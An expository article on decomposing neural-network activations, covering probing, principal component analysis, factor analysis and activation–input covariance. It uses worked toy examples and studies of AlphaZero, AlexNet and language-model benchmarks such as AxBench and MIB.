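# Decomposing neural network activations into factors and relating single neurons to their inputs

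## Activations, concepts and covariance

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. The input might be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the pieces on a chessboard, encoded as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses or labels the intermediate numbers, and a mid-sized network can produce several hundred thousand of them for one input.

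Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can propose concepts that the network might use and look for the parts that correspond to them. Or they can break the network into parts without a list of concepts, then work out what each part does. One reason to work without a list is that networks often solve problems in ways people would not think of. The paper mentions a small network that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

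Factoring and activation–input covariance are two methods that need no list. Factoring describes a layer's output as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Activation–input covariance measures, one neuron at a time, which elements of the input rise and fall with the neuron's activation. Both have long histories in statistics and neuroscience.

A *neuron* is one coordinate of a layer's output after the nonlinearity, and its *activation* is its value for a given input. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters at every position of an image or board, so their output is a grid with one channel per filter. A neuron in such a layer is one channel at one position. A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons, written as a vector with one weight per neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated things. Directions matter because they may isolate something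 that no single neuron isolates.

A *concept* is a property of the input that a person has defined in advance, such as "White has both bishops". A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. An *input feature* is one measured element of the input itself, such as a pixel or the presence of a white knight on f3. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, including units that no human has words for. They count something as a feature only if it also has a causal effect on the network's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues think that nobody has yet given a satisfying formal definition of "feature". The narrow sense of "concept" is the useful one here because it separates what the researcher defined from what was already in the network.

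### A layer with two neurons

A very small example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the input can contain two features, A and B, which are independent of each other and each present with probability 0.1. Write A = 1 when feature A is present and A = 0 when it is absent, and likewise for B. The toy layer has two neurons:

neuron 1 = 2A + B
neuron 2 = A + 2B

Only four kinds of observation can occur.

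| Features present | Probability | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.09 | 2 | 1 |
| B only | 0.09 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 0.01 | 3 | 3 |

Each neuron has a mean activation of 0.3. A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its activation from the mean, which equals the average squared activation minus the squared mean. For neuron 1, the average squared activation is 0.09 × 4 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.54, so the variance is 0.54 − 0.3² = 0.45. Neuron 2 has the same variance by symmetry.

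The covariance of two quantities x and y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

cov(x, y) = E[xy] − E[x] E[y]

The covariance of x and y is positive when they tend to be above their means together. For the two neurons, the average product is 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.45. Subtracting the product of their means, 0.09, gives a covariance of 0.36. A layer's covariance matrix has the variance of each neuron on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. For these two neurons, both diagonal entries are 0.45 and both off-diagonal entries are 0.36.

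Covariance depends on the scale of each neuron's outputs. If neuron 1's outputs were ten times as large, its covariance with neuron 2 would rise from 0.36 to 3.6, though the relation between them would be no stronger. Correlation removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). It ranges from −1 to 1, and for the toy layer it is 0.36 / 0.45 = 0.8.

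So the neurons correlate strongly even though the features are independent. The correlation comes entirely from how the layer mixes A and B, and someone who could see only the activations would have to undo the mixing to discover the two separate features. Covariance also measures only linear relationships. If x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y is the square of x, then x completely determines y, but their covariance is zero.

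### Probing for named concepts

When a researcher does have a concept in mind, the standard technique is a probe. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records a layer's activations for each, and separately determines the concept's value for each input. Linear regression then finds weights w and a constant b that bring w·z + b as close as possible to the concept's value, where z is the vector of activations. For a yes-or-no concept, logistic regression replaces linear regression. If the fitted formula also predicts the concept on inputs not used in the fitting, the layer carries information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract. The weights w are a direction in the sense defined above.

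A probe for A works perfectly on the toy layer, because two thirds of neuron 1 minus one third of neuron 2 equals A in all four rows of the table. But a researcher who tests only for A gets no hint that the layer also represents B. However good the regression is, a probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to test.

How much that matters depends on how good the list is, and few domains have a better one than chess. Players have been naming properties of positions for centuries, and programmers have written code to compute many of them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used these properties to study AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. They applied factoring and activation–input covariance as well as probing to the same network, so their study is the natural reference point for both methods.

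AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For each position, the network estimates the expected result of the game and gives a probability for every possible next move, and the search uses both to look ahead. Training begins with random weights. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. AlphaZero was chosen because its training uses no human games, so any human concepts it represents cannot have been copied from human data, as they might have been in a network trained on such data.

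The network's input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 board. Twelve binary planes mark where each side's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king stand, and two more record repetitions of the position. The input includes these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, 112 in all. The other seven planes hold castling rights, the side to move and move counters. The board always appears from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is.

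After an initial convolution, the network has 20 blocks, and McGrath and colleagues treat each as one layer. Each block adds the result of two convolutions to the previous block's output, then replaces negative values with zero and caps values at 15. Networks whose blocks add to their input in this way are called residual networks. Each block outputs 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 16,384 activations.

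McGrath and colleagues took their first concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with hand-written rules. They used the publicly available sub-functions of its evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves, including forks, pins and various pawn structures. Each concept is a function from the input to a number. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every block and at many points during training. Because a probe with 16,384 weights can easily overfit, they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

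They scored the numerical concepts by r², which is 1 when the probe predicts the concept exactly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. As a control, they trained a probe on the raw input instead of the activations. A concept such as the number of pawns is easy to compute from the board, so a high score for it shows nothing about the network. As a second control, they trained a probe to predict random numbers. Some results are striking. For example, from 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on the later blocks predicts Stockfish's total evaluation with an r² above 0.75.

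An intermediate r² is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that activates on the square of an enemy queen that can be captured. The channel contains all the information needed, but the penalty may leave the probe with nonzero weights only on the squares where queens can most often be captured, which keeps r² below 1. A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the concept. Testing on held-out positions does not rule this out, because the correlation will usually hold there too.

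A probe's errors can be more informative than its score. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation at block 10 was furthest off. In twelve of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function needn't account for this, because its search plays exchanges out before scoring, while AlphaZero's network seems to take account of the capture directly. The researchers recognised the pattern because they play chess and hanging queens are easy to see. Other features outside the list may be harder to recognise.

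McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that working from a fixed set of concepts risks overlooking anything outside the set and biases the picture of the network towards what the set contains. They therefore added what they call a preliminary section, in which they split each block's activations into non-negative factors and computed the covariance of single neurons with the input planes.

### Building the activation matrix

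Factoring starts from an *activation matrix*, a table with one row per observation and one column per neuron. Any of several decisions made in building the table can change the resulting factors.

The first step is to choose a layer. In AlphaZero, factorising only the final block would miss a good deal of information. Late in training, linear probes for threats and material imbalance perform best at an early block and much worse at later ones. The network may use this information as an intermediate result and then discard it, or it may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

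For the probes, McGrath and colleagues treated a whole position as one observation, which gives each observation 16,384 numbers. They used a single square as the observation for the factorisation. They took 10,000 positions, cut each into its 64 squares and stacked the results, which gives 640,000 rows and only 256 columns. Each column pools one channel over the whole board, so it represents 64 neurons rather than one. This assumes that a channel means much the same thing on every square. The assumption is plausible because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, though nothing enforces it in the deeper blocks.

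Using single squares as rows gives a much more reliable estimate of the covariance matrix. With 256 columns, the matrix has about 65,000 entries, estimated from 640,000 rows. With whole positions as rows, it would have 268 million entries, estimated from only 10,000 rows. After centring, those rows can vary in at most 9,999 independent directions, so at least 6,385 of the 16,384 directions would have a sample variance of exactly zero, whatever the network does. The drawback of using single squares is that a pattern spread over several squares no longer appears in any one row, except to the extent that the network has already gathered it there. In language models, each row is usually a token (a word or piece of a word), and the columns are the coordinates of the layer's output at that token.

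Covariances between activations depend on the dataset as well as the network. McGrath and colleagues used human games from the ChessBase archive for the probes, even though AlphaZero had trained on none. Because this set of games is fixed, any change between two training checkpoints must come from the network, whereas AlphaZero's own games would change as it trained. But even with fixed games, two neurons that respond to unrelated features will covary if those features tend to occur in the same games.

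Researchers need to keep part of the data out of the fitting so they can check the result on it. For the probes, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games, removed duplicate positions, and then randomly sampled separate training, validation and test positions. For the numerical concepts, they used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. Removing duplicates matters in chess because thousands of games share the same opening moves. However, two positions one move apart are not duplicates, so a random split can still put them in different sets. Keeping all positions from a game in the same set would prevent this, as would keeping all tokens from a document together when the data is text.

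Centring means subtracting each column's mean from it, so that the column averages zero. In the toy layer, this means subtracting 0.3 from both neurons' activations. Without centring, the average squares and products measure distance from zero instead of from the mean, so a neuron that always outputs 10 looks very active even though its output is the same for every input. The means should be computed from the training rows and subtracted from both the training and held-out rows. Non-negative factorisation skips centring because it requires non-negative data, and centring would introduce negative numbers.

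Scaling divides each centred column by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. Without scaling, neurons with large outputs count for more, and perhaps they should if the next layer responds to them more. Scaling makes every neuron count equally, including some that hardly do anything. For example, if a neuron outputs 0.01 once in 10,000 observations and zero otherwise, its standard deviation is about 0.0001, so scaling turns that 0.01 into about 100. Columns with zero variance must be removed before scaling, since dividing by zero is undefined.

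The choice can affect conclusions. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares similarities between language-model representations before and after scaling each dimension in this way. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.96 on one set of English sentences but only 0.65 on another.

### When one activation swamps the rest

Variance uses squared distances from the mean, so a single extreme value can outweigh all the others. For example, neuron 1 of the toy layer has a variance of 0.45 over 1,000 observations in the proportions given earlier. Adding one observation in which neuron 1 outputs 1,000 and neuron 2 outputs 0 raises that variance to about 998, more than 99.9 per cent of the layer's total. The covariance of the two neurons drops from 0.36 to 0.06, and their correlation from 0.8 to 0.003. If both neurons output 1,000 in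 the added observation, the correlation rises to 0.9999 instead. In both cases, the matrix is no longer much use for learning about A and B.

Removing the stray row restores the correlation of 0.8. Scaling doesn't help, because the correlation of 0.003 already includes division by the standard deviations. Centring hardly helps either, because the stray row shifts neuron 1's mean by only about 1. AlphaZero is partly protected, since no activation in a block's output can exceed 15. With a stray value of 15 rather than 1,000, the correlation in the first case would be 0.65, which is still wrong but much closer to 0.8.

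Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often have no such ceiling, and extreme values do occur. Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), investigated how a few "rogue" dimensions dominate a common measure of similarity between representations. Later work has concentrated on "massive activations". The usual definition, quoted in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), is an activation that exceeds 100 in absolute value and is at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Massive activations occur in a handful of coordinates, mostly at a single token, and barely change from one text to another. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so the definition does not fit them.

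Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one direction must account for at least M / (M + R) of the sum of squares in a text's uncentred activation matrix, where M is the squared length of the first token's activation vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They measured spikes in the length of the first token's vector by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. If a text has 1,000 other tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of theirs, M / R is 1,000 and the share is at least 99.9 per cent. To prevent the spike in LLaMA3 8B, they deleted one component's contribution to the first token at the first layer. The length of the token's vector then stayed within a factor of two of the others, and the layers no longer collapsed onto one direction.

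Centred activations give much the same result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models, including GPT-2 and several from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They recorded the output of the middle block over five million tokens of Wikipedia text, with one document per sequence and no padding tokens, which is a good template for constructing a transformer's activation matrix. A single direction held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in these matrices. A method that tries to reproduce as much variance as possible can therefore score very well by reproducing that one direction accurately. Delisle and Tan report a decomposition of Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

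Leaving out each text's first token is the obvious remedy and sometimes works. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that this cut the dominant direction's share from 97 per cent to 3. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent, so there the researcher has to look for extreme rows wherever they occur. A list of known bad columns can't replace checking each trained model, because the columns can differ between training runs. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two runs shared any of their three largest channels. In their own smaller model, the channels stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so a short sample of text may be enough to find them.

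Moving to another layer can also help. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the massive activations to a few early blocks that add them and a few late blocks that cancel them with values of opposite sign. The activations remain in the layers in between, which make up most of the network. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) describes a different problem in the last layer, where some coordinates can take extreme values on most inputs, not just on particular tokens. Dropping rows doesn't fix this, so the researcher has to centre and scale the columns or set the worst of them aside.

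The network may still need the extreme values. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest activations in a small language model to zero, which cut its accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent. Zeroing four random ones made no real difference. They found massive activations outside transformers too, including in a residual network for images, an architecture related to AlphaZero's. They also cite earlier work in which replacing massive activations with their average value did almost no harm, which suggests that the network relies on them as constants. A constant matters to the computation but carries no information about which features are present, so a researcher looking for features probably loses little by leaving it out.

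Delisle and Tan's own solution keeps every row. They subtract each activation vector's component along the dominant direction, decompose what remains, and add the component back when they need to reconstruct the layer's full output.

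## Principal components and factor analysis

The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan subtract is the kind of direction that principal component analysis, or PCA, finds first. PCA finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on until there are as many directions as neurons. Researchers have used PCA on neural networks for decades. Barez and colleagues recount that Jeffrey Elman applied it in 1991 to a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, to track how the network's hidden state changed from word to word.

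Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis, but it models the activations as the result of a few hidden causes shared by many neurons, plus noise specific to each neuron. In their standard forms, both methods use only the covariance matrix, so they take little computation. However, very different layers can have the same covariance matrix, and neither method can distinguish them.

### Finding the components

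Let x be the vector of centred activations for one observation and C the layer's covariance matrix. Pick a direction v of length 1. An observation's *score* on v is the weighted sum v·x, and the variance of the scores over the dataset is v′Cv, where v′ is v written as a row. PCA looks for the v that makes this variance as large as possible. Calculus gives a condition that the best v must satisfy:

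Cv = λv

This condition means that multiplying v by C may stretch v but doesn't turn it. Such vectors are the *eigenvectors* of C, and the amount of stretching, λ, is the *eigenvalue*. Substituting the condition into the variance gives v′Cv = λv′v = λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance of the scores along its eigenvector. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second has the next largest, and so on. Because C is symmetric, the components are at right angles, and scores on different components are uncorrelated.

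The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the neurons' variances. Dividing an eigenvalue by this sum gives the share of the variance that its component explains.

For the toy layer, C has 0.45 on the diagonal and 0.36 off it. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (0.81, 0.81), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.09, −0.09), so both vectors are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.09. The total variance is 0.90, so the sum of the two neurons explains 90 per cent of it and their difference 10 per cent. Scaling both vectors to length 1 gives weights of 0.71 and 0.71 for the sum component, and 0.71 and −0.71 for the difference component. The scores are as follows.

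| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score on sum | Score on difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 1 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| B only | 1 | 2 | 1.70 | −0.71 |
| both | 3 | 3 | 3.82 | 0 |

The sum component counts how many features are present but gives A and B the same score. The difference component separates A from B but gives the same score when both are present as when neither is. Neither component is A or B, though the two scores together contain all the information. Adding them in the right proportions would recover A, but PCA's output doesn't indicate those proportions.

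When A appears, the activations move by (2, 1), and when B appears, they move by (1, 2). These two directions are 37 degrees apart. Principal components are always 90 degrees apart, so they can't match both.

PCA recovers features exactly when the features are uncorrelated, their directions are at right angles and their variances differ. If neuron 1 equalled A and neuron 2 equalled B, the first two conditions would hold, but both neurons would have a variance of 0.09. Every direction would then explain half of the total variance, and sampling noise would determine which directions PCA returned. If B were present with probability 0.2 instead, its variance would be 0.16 and PCA would return the two neurons.

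The components depend on the dataset because the variances do. Suppose the toy layer stays the same but B occurs in only 1 of every 100 observations. The first component then explains 97 per cent of the variance and lies within 3 degrees of A's direction. Someone looking at it would conclude that the layer mostly represents A, though the network responds to B exactly as before.

### How many components to keep

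A layer with thousands of neurons has thousands of components, and the aim is to examine fewer. Keeping the first k approximates each observation as the mean activations plus each kept component multiplied by the observation's score on it. No other set of k directions gives a smaller average squared error, and that error equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

In the toy layer, the activation is (2, 1) when only feature A is present. Keeping only the sum component changes it to (1.5, 1.5), which is also the result when only feature B is present. The approximation therefore retains 90 per cent of the variance but loses the difference between the two features.

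Researchers choose k in several ways. The simplest is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 80 or 99 per cent. Another is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order and look for an elbow where they level off, though two people may see the elbow in different places. If the columns are scaled to a variance of 1, a common rule is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, since each of these explains more variance than a single neuron has. This tends to keep too many components, because sampling error alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

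Parallel analysis corrects for that by shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately, which preserves every neuron's distribution but destroys the correlations between neurons. Researchers repeat this many times to estimate how large the eigenvalues get by chance, then keep only the components whose eigenvalues are larger. The shuffling should account for how the data was collected. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, and treating them as separate observations makes the estimated chance level too low.

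With scaling, the toy layer's eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. An 80 per cent variance threshold, the rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1, and parallel analysis all keep the sum component and drop the difference component, which is the only one that distinguishes A from B. These methods can estimate how many directions stand out in variance, but that number may differ from the number of features.

### A model with separate noise for each neuron

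Psychologists developed factor analysis in the early twentieth century to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Applied to a layer, the model is

x = Wz + ε

where x is again the vector of centred activations. The vector z holds the values of k factors, which the model takes to be uncorrelated with one another, with mean 0 and variance 1. The matrix W has one row per neuron and one column per factor. Its entries are the *loadings*, which give the strength of each neuron's part in each factor. The last term, ε, is noise. Each neuron's noise has its own variance and is uncorrelated with the factors and with every other neuron's noise.

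These assumptions determine what the covariance matrix must look like:

C = WW′ + Ψ

Here Ψ is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. Because its off-diagonal entries are zero, the factors alone have to account for every covariance between neurons. A neuron's variance is the sum of its *communality*, the part that comes from the factors, and its noise variance. The communality is the sum of the neuron's squared loadings.

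PCA makes no such split. Suppose a third neuron joins the toy layer, with a variance of 10 and no correlation with the other two. PCA's first component is now the new neuron alone, with 92 per cent of the variance. Factor analysis assigns all of that neuron's variance to noise and leaves the factor shared by the other two unchanged. This is useful if the new neuron's activity is uninteresting, but if the neuron represents a feature that no other neuron shares, the model treats a real feature as noise.

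In a trained network, the "noise" term ε is the part of the activations that the chosen number of shared factors doesn't explain. Test scores and recordings from living neurons also contain random error, but a trained network usually gives the same activations every time it receives the same input.

Rescaling a neuron's activations changes the principal components, but in a factor model fitted by maximum likelihood it only rescales that neuron's loadings and noise. Adding a fourth principal component leaves the first three unchanged, whereas adding a fourth factor can change all the others.

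### Fitting one factor to the toy layer

The principal-factor method is an old way of fitting the model, and simple enough to do by hand. It works on the correlation matrix, where every neuron has a variance of 1. Replacing the 1s on the diagonal with the communalities would remove the noise from the matrix, and its leading eigenvectors would then give the loadings. The communalities are unknown, so the method starts with a guess and improves it.

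1. Guess each neuron's communality. The usual guess is the share of its variance that linear regression can predict from the other neurons. For the toy layer this is the squared correlation, 0.8² = 0.64.
2. Put the guesses on the diagonal. The matrix now has 0.64 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its leading eigenvector is still the sum direction, with eigenvalue 0.64 + 0.8 = 1.44.
3. Compute the loadings by multiplying the unit-length eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Both neurons get a loading of 0.85.
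4. Square the loadings to get new communalities, 0.72 each, and return to step 2.

The next three rounds give 0.76, 0.78 and 0.79. Each new estimate is the average of the previous one and 0.8, so the estimates converge to 0.80. Every entry of the matrix is then 0.8 and its other eigenvalue is 0, so a second factor would explain nothing. The final loadings are 0.89 for both neurons.

In the original units, the factor accounts for 0.36 of each neuron's variance and noise accounts for the other 0.09. This gives a total variance of 0.45, and the shared factor gives a covariance of 0.36, so the model reproduces the layer's covariance matrix exactly. However, it describes the layer wrongly. The layer contains two independent features and no noise, but the model describes one common cause, which is high when either A or B is present, and treats the difference between them as noise. Because the fit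 is exact, no measure of how well the model reproduces the covariances could reveal the mistake.

Two neurons are also too few to determine even one factor. They give three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but the model has four unknowns (two loadings and two noise variances). Loadings of 1 and 0.8 would reproduce the correlation just as well as two loadings of 0.89. The method found equal loadings because it started from equal guesses. With three neurons the counts match, and in a real layer with a modest number of factors there are many more covariances than unknowns. But with two or more factors there is a different ambiguity, which a larger layer does not remove.

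### Why single factors stay undetermined

Suppose the researcher fits two factors to the toy layer and allows no noise. The correct factors are A and B, each centred and divided by its standard deviation of 0.3. The loadings are then 0.6 and 0.3 for neuron 1, and 0.3 and 0.6 for neuron 2. Each neuron has a variance of 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45, and their covariance is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The sum and difference components, scaled to a variance of 1, can also serve as the factors. Their loadings are 0.64 and 0.21 for neuron 1, and 0.64 and −0.21 for neuron 2, which again give a variance of 0.45 and a covariance of 0.36. The two sets of factors differ by a 45-degree rotation, and every rotation in between fits equally well.

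The same holds for a layer of any size. If R is a matrix that rotates the factors, replacing W by WR and z by R′z changes nothing observable. Because RR′ is the identity matrix, WRR′z equals Wz and WRR′W′ equals WW′. The new factors are also still uncorrelated with variance 1. More data doesn't help choose between rotations, since they all predict the same covariance matrix.

With enough neurons, the data can determine the subspace that the factors span, along with each neuron's communality and noise. It is reasonable to say that ten factors account for most of the variance that a layer's neurons share, but saying that factor 3 represents something in particular requires a reason to prefer one rotation of the factors to the others.

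The usual reason for choosing a particular rotation is simplicity. Varimax, the best-known criterion, rotates the factors until each has a few large loadings and many small ones. On the toy layer it happens to return A and B, because each feature loads mainly on a different neuron and the arrangement is symmetrical. If neuron 2 were A + B instead of A + 2B, varimax would return factors 17 degrees away from the true features. So varimax can work when the network gives each feature its own small group of neurons, but anyone using it has to argue that the network does this.

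PCA avoids the ambiguity by choosing each component in turn to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. The components are unique apart from their signs, as long as no eigenvalues are tied. This uniqueness comes from PCA's rule for choosing components, so it is not evidence that the network uses those directions.

### Components against neurons in AlexNet

The best empirical case for principal components comes from AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier from 2012. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared principal components with single neurons in every layer of the network. They fitted the components to each layer's activations, sampled for images from ImageNet, the labelled photographs that AlexNet had learned to classify. They then asked how completely the leading components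 describe each layer and how easily people can interpret them.

Dey and colleagues measured completeness in two ways, the simpler of which is explained variance. The largest contrast they highlight between principal components and single neurons is in fc1, the first layer in which every neuron receives input from the whole image. To cover 80 per cent of the variance in this layer of 4,096 neurons, they needed either 42 principal components (about 1 per cent of the directions) or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance (about 68 per cent of the neurons).

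PCA was bound to explain more variance in this comparison, because no set of 42 directions can explain more than the first 42 components. But the size of the gap means that the neurons in fc1 are heavily correlated and that most of the layer's variation lies in a small subspace. The number of features need not be 42, just as the toy layer's single large component doesn't mean that the layer has only one feature.

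Dey and colleagues also measured how far AlexNet's classification accuracy fell as they cumulatively removed components from a layer, starting with the highest variance. They did the same with neurons. In most layers, removing the leading components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of leading neurons.

Removing components gives better evidence than measuring their variance, since a direction could have high variance and still not affect the output. But 42 components carry far more variance than 42 neurons, so removing the components takes out much more of the signal. Removing the same amount of variance in both cases would show whether the components matter more relative to their variance. Removing 42 components together also tests only the subspace they span. Removing any other 42 directions that span the same subspace would reduce accuracy by exactly the same amount,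 so the result is little evidence about whether the individual components are the right ones.

Dey and colleagues used human judges to test the individual components. For each component or neuron, they chose evenly spaced points along its direction and displayed images corresponding to each point. If a component encoded the angle of an edge, for example, the images should show an edge gradually turning. Each of 22 participants saw two versions of such a sequence, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent transition from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

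It is a neat test because participants don't have to name anything, which leaves them less room to read their own ideas into the pictures. The test measures whether a change along the direction is visible and continuous. The toy layer's difference component would probably pass, since its images would run from B through a middle ground to A, even though it combines two unrelated features. Also, only twenty-two people took part, and AlexNet is small and old by current standards. The comparison goes back to Dey's 2021 thesis, *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*.

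### Variance and importance

However well PCA does on AlexNet, one objection to it is that its components must be at right angles to each other, while features need not be. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, suspected that this was why PCA missed one of the known properties of artificial filters in an earlier experiment.

The other objection is that variance doesn't measure importance. Suppose a neuron in the layer after the toy layer has a weight of 10 on neuron 1 and −10 on neuron 2. Its value before the nonlinearity is 10(A − B), which depends only on the component with 10 per cent of the variance, not the one with 90 per cent. The next layer's weights can amplify a low-variance direction or cancel a high-variance one, and the covariance matrix contains no information about those weights.

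Rare features are at a particular disadvantage because they add little variance. A feature that is present with probability p and moves the activations by a distance s when it appears adds s²p(1 − p) to the total variance. A feature found in one token in 10,000 would therefore have to move the activations 30 times as far as one found in one token in 10 to add as much variance. Massive activations, by contrast, add a great deal of variance but carry little information.

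Two benchmarks from 2025 show how much this matters in language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single direction can be used to detect a concept in text and to make a model write about it. It used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, small open models from Google, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 passages that expressed it, and the Gemma models supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast. Some test passages were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

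For PCA, Wu and colleagues took activations from passages that expressed the concept, subtracted their mean, and used the first principal component as the concept's direction. They measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PCA averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.56 to 0.71 across the four layers. An even simpler method, subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, scored 0.94.

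The way the benchmark uses PCA makes a poor result likely. Subtracting the mean of the passages about a concept removes what they have in common, so the first component describes how they differ, which may be in length, style or a massive activation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they fitted PCA to all the passages instead. They call its better-than-chance result impressive for an unsupervised method, which is a little generous, since somebody had already selected the passages for the concept.

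To steer a model, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answered an instruction. A language model then judged whether the answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, giving a combined score from 0 to 2. PCA scored 0.11, the difference in averages 0.24, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.89. Linear probes were among the best detectors but scored only 0.10, no better than PCA, so a direction that detects a concept well is evidently not always good for steering.

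PCA trailed sparse autoencoders by a smaller margin. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They averaged 0.70 for detection and 0.17 for steering, and PCA's win rate against them in steering was 43 per cent, counting ties as half a win. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's unfavourable verdict on sparse autoencoders, so their place in the ranking may change.

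The other benchmark, *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests PCA more fairly because it allows several components to be used together. It starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate step in a model's reasoning. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the model might first work out the position of the correct answer and then look up the letter printed there. The researchers ran the model on one question but replaced some of the model's features with their values from another question, whose correct answer was in a different position. If those features encode only position, the model should now give the letter at the new position in the original question.

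They decomposed the activations by several methods and trained a mask for each to choose which components to replace. They computed PCA's components from the activations alone but used the hypothesis to choose among them. They also compared the untransformed coordinates of the hidden vector and distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn the directions themselves. The table gives the percentage of replacements that had the predicted effect in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. ARC consists of school science questions, MCQA of very simple questions about the colours of objects, and RAVEL of facts about cities.

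| Variable | Single coordinates | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Easy): position of answer | 69 | 72 | 55 | 74 |
| ARC (Easy): answer letter | 85 | 84 | 74 | 88 |
| RAVEL: country | 53 | 48 | 50 | 58 |
| RAVEL: continent | 68 | 62 | 64 | 75 |
| MCQA: position of answer | 66 | 53 | 58 | 77 |
| MCQA: answer letter | 86 | 65 | 80 | 94 |

On the science questions, PCA does about as well as single coordinates and much better than the sparse autoencoder. It also roughly matches single coordinates on a GPT-2 Small task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something. It falls behind on the facts about cities and does badly on the colour questions (MCQA). Mueller and colleagues suspect that the poor MCQA result comes from a shortage of data. MCQA has only about 100 training examples. If each contributes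 one vector, PCA can return at most about 100 components for a layer with thousands of coordinates, and it can't capture anything outside their span.

The averages understate how well PCA can do on the colour questions. In Llama, PCA's best layer reached 99 per cent for the answer letter and 74 per cent for the position, compared with 100 and 73 per cent for single coordinates. A researcher who can search through the layers may therefore lose little by using PCA, at least in that model. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, however, PCA's best layer reached only 76 per cent for the answer letter, compared with 94 per cent for single coordinates.

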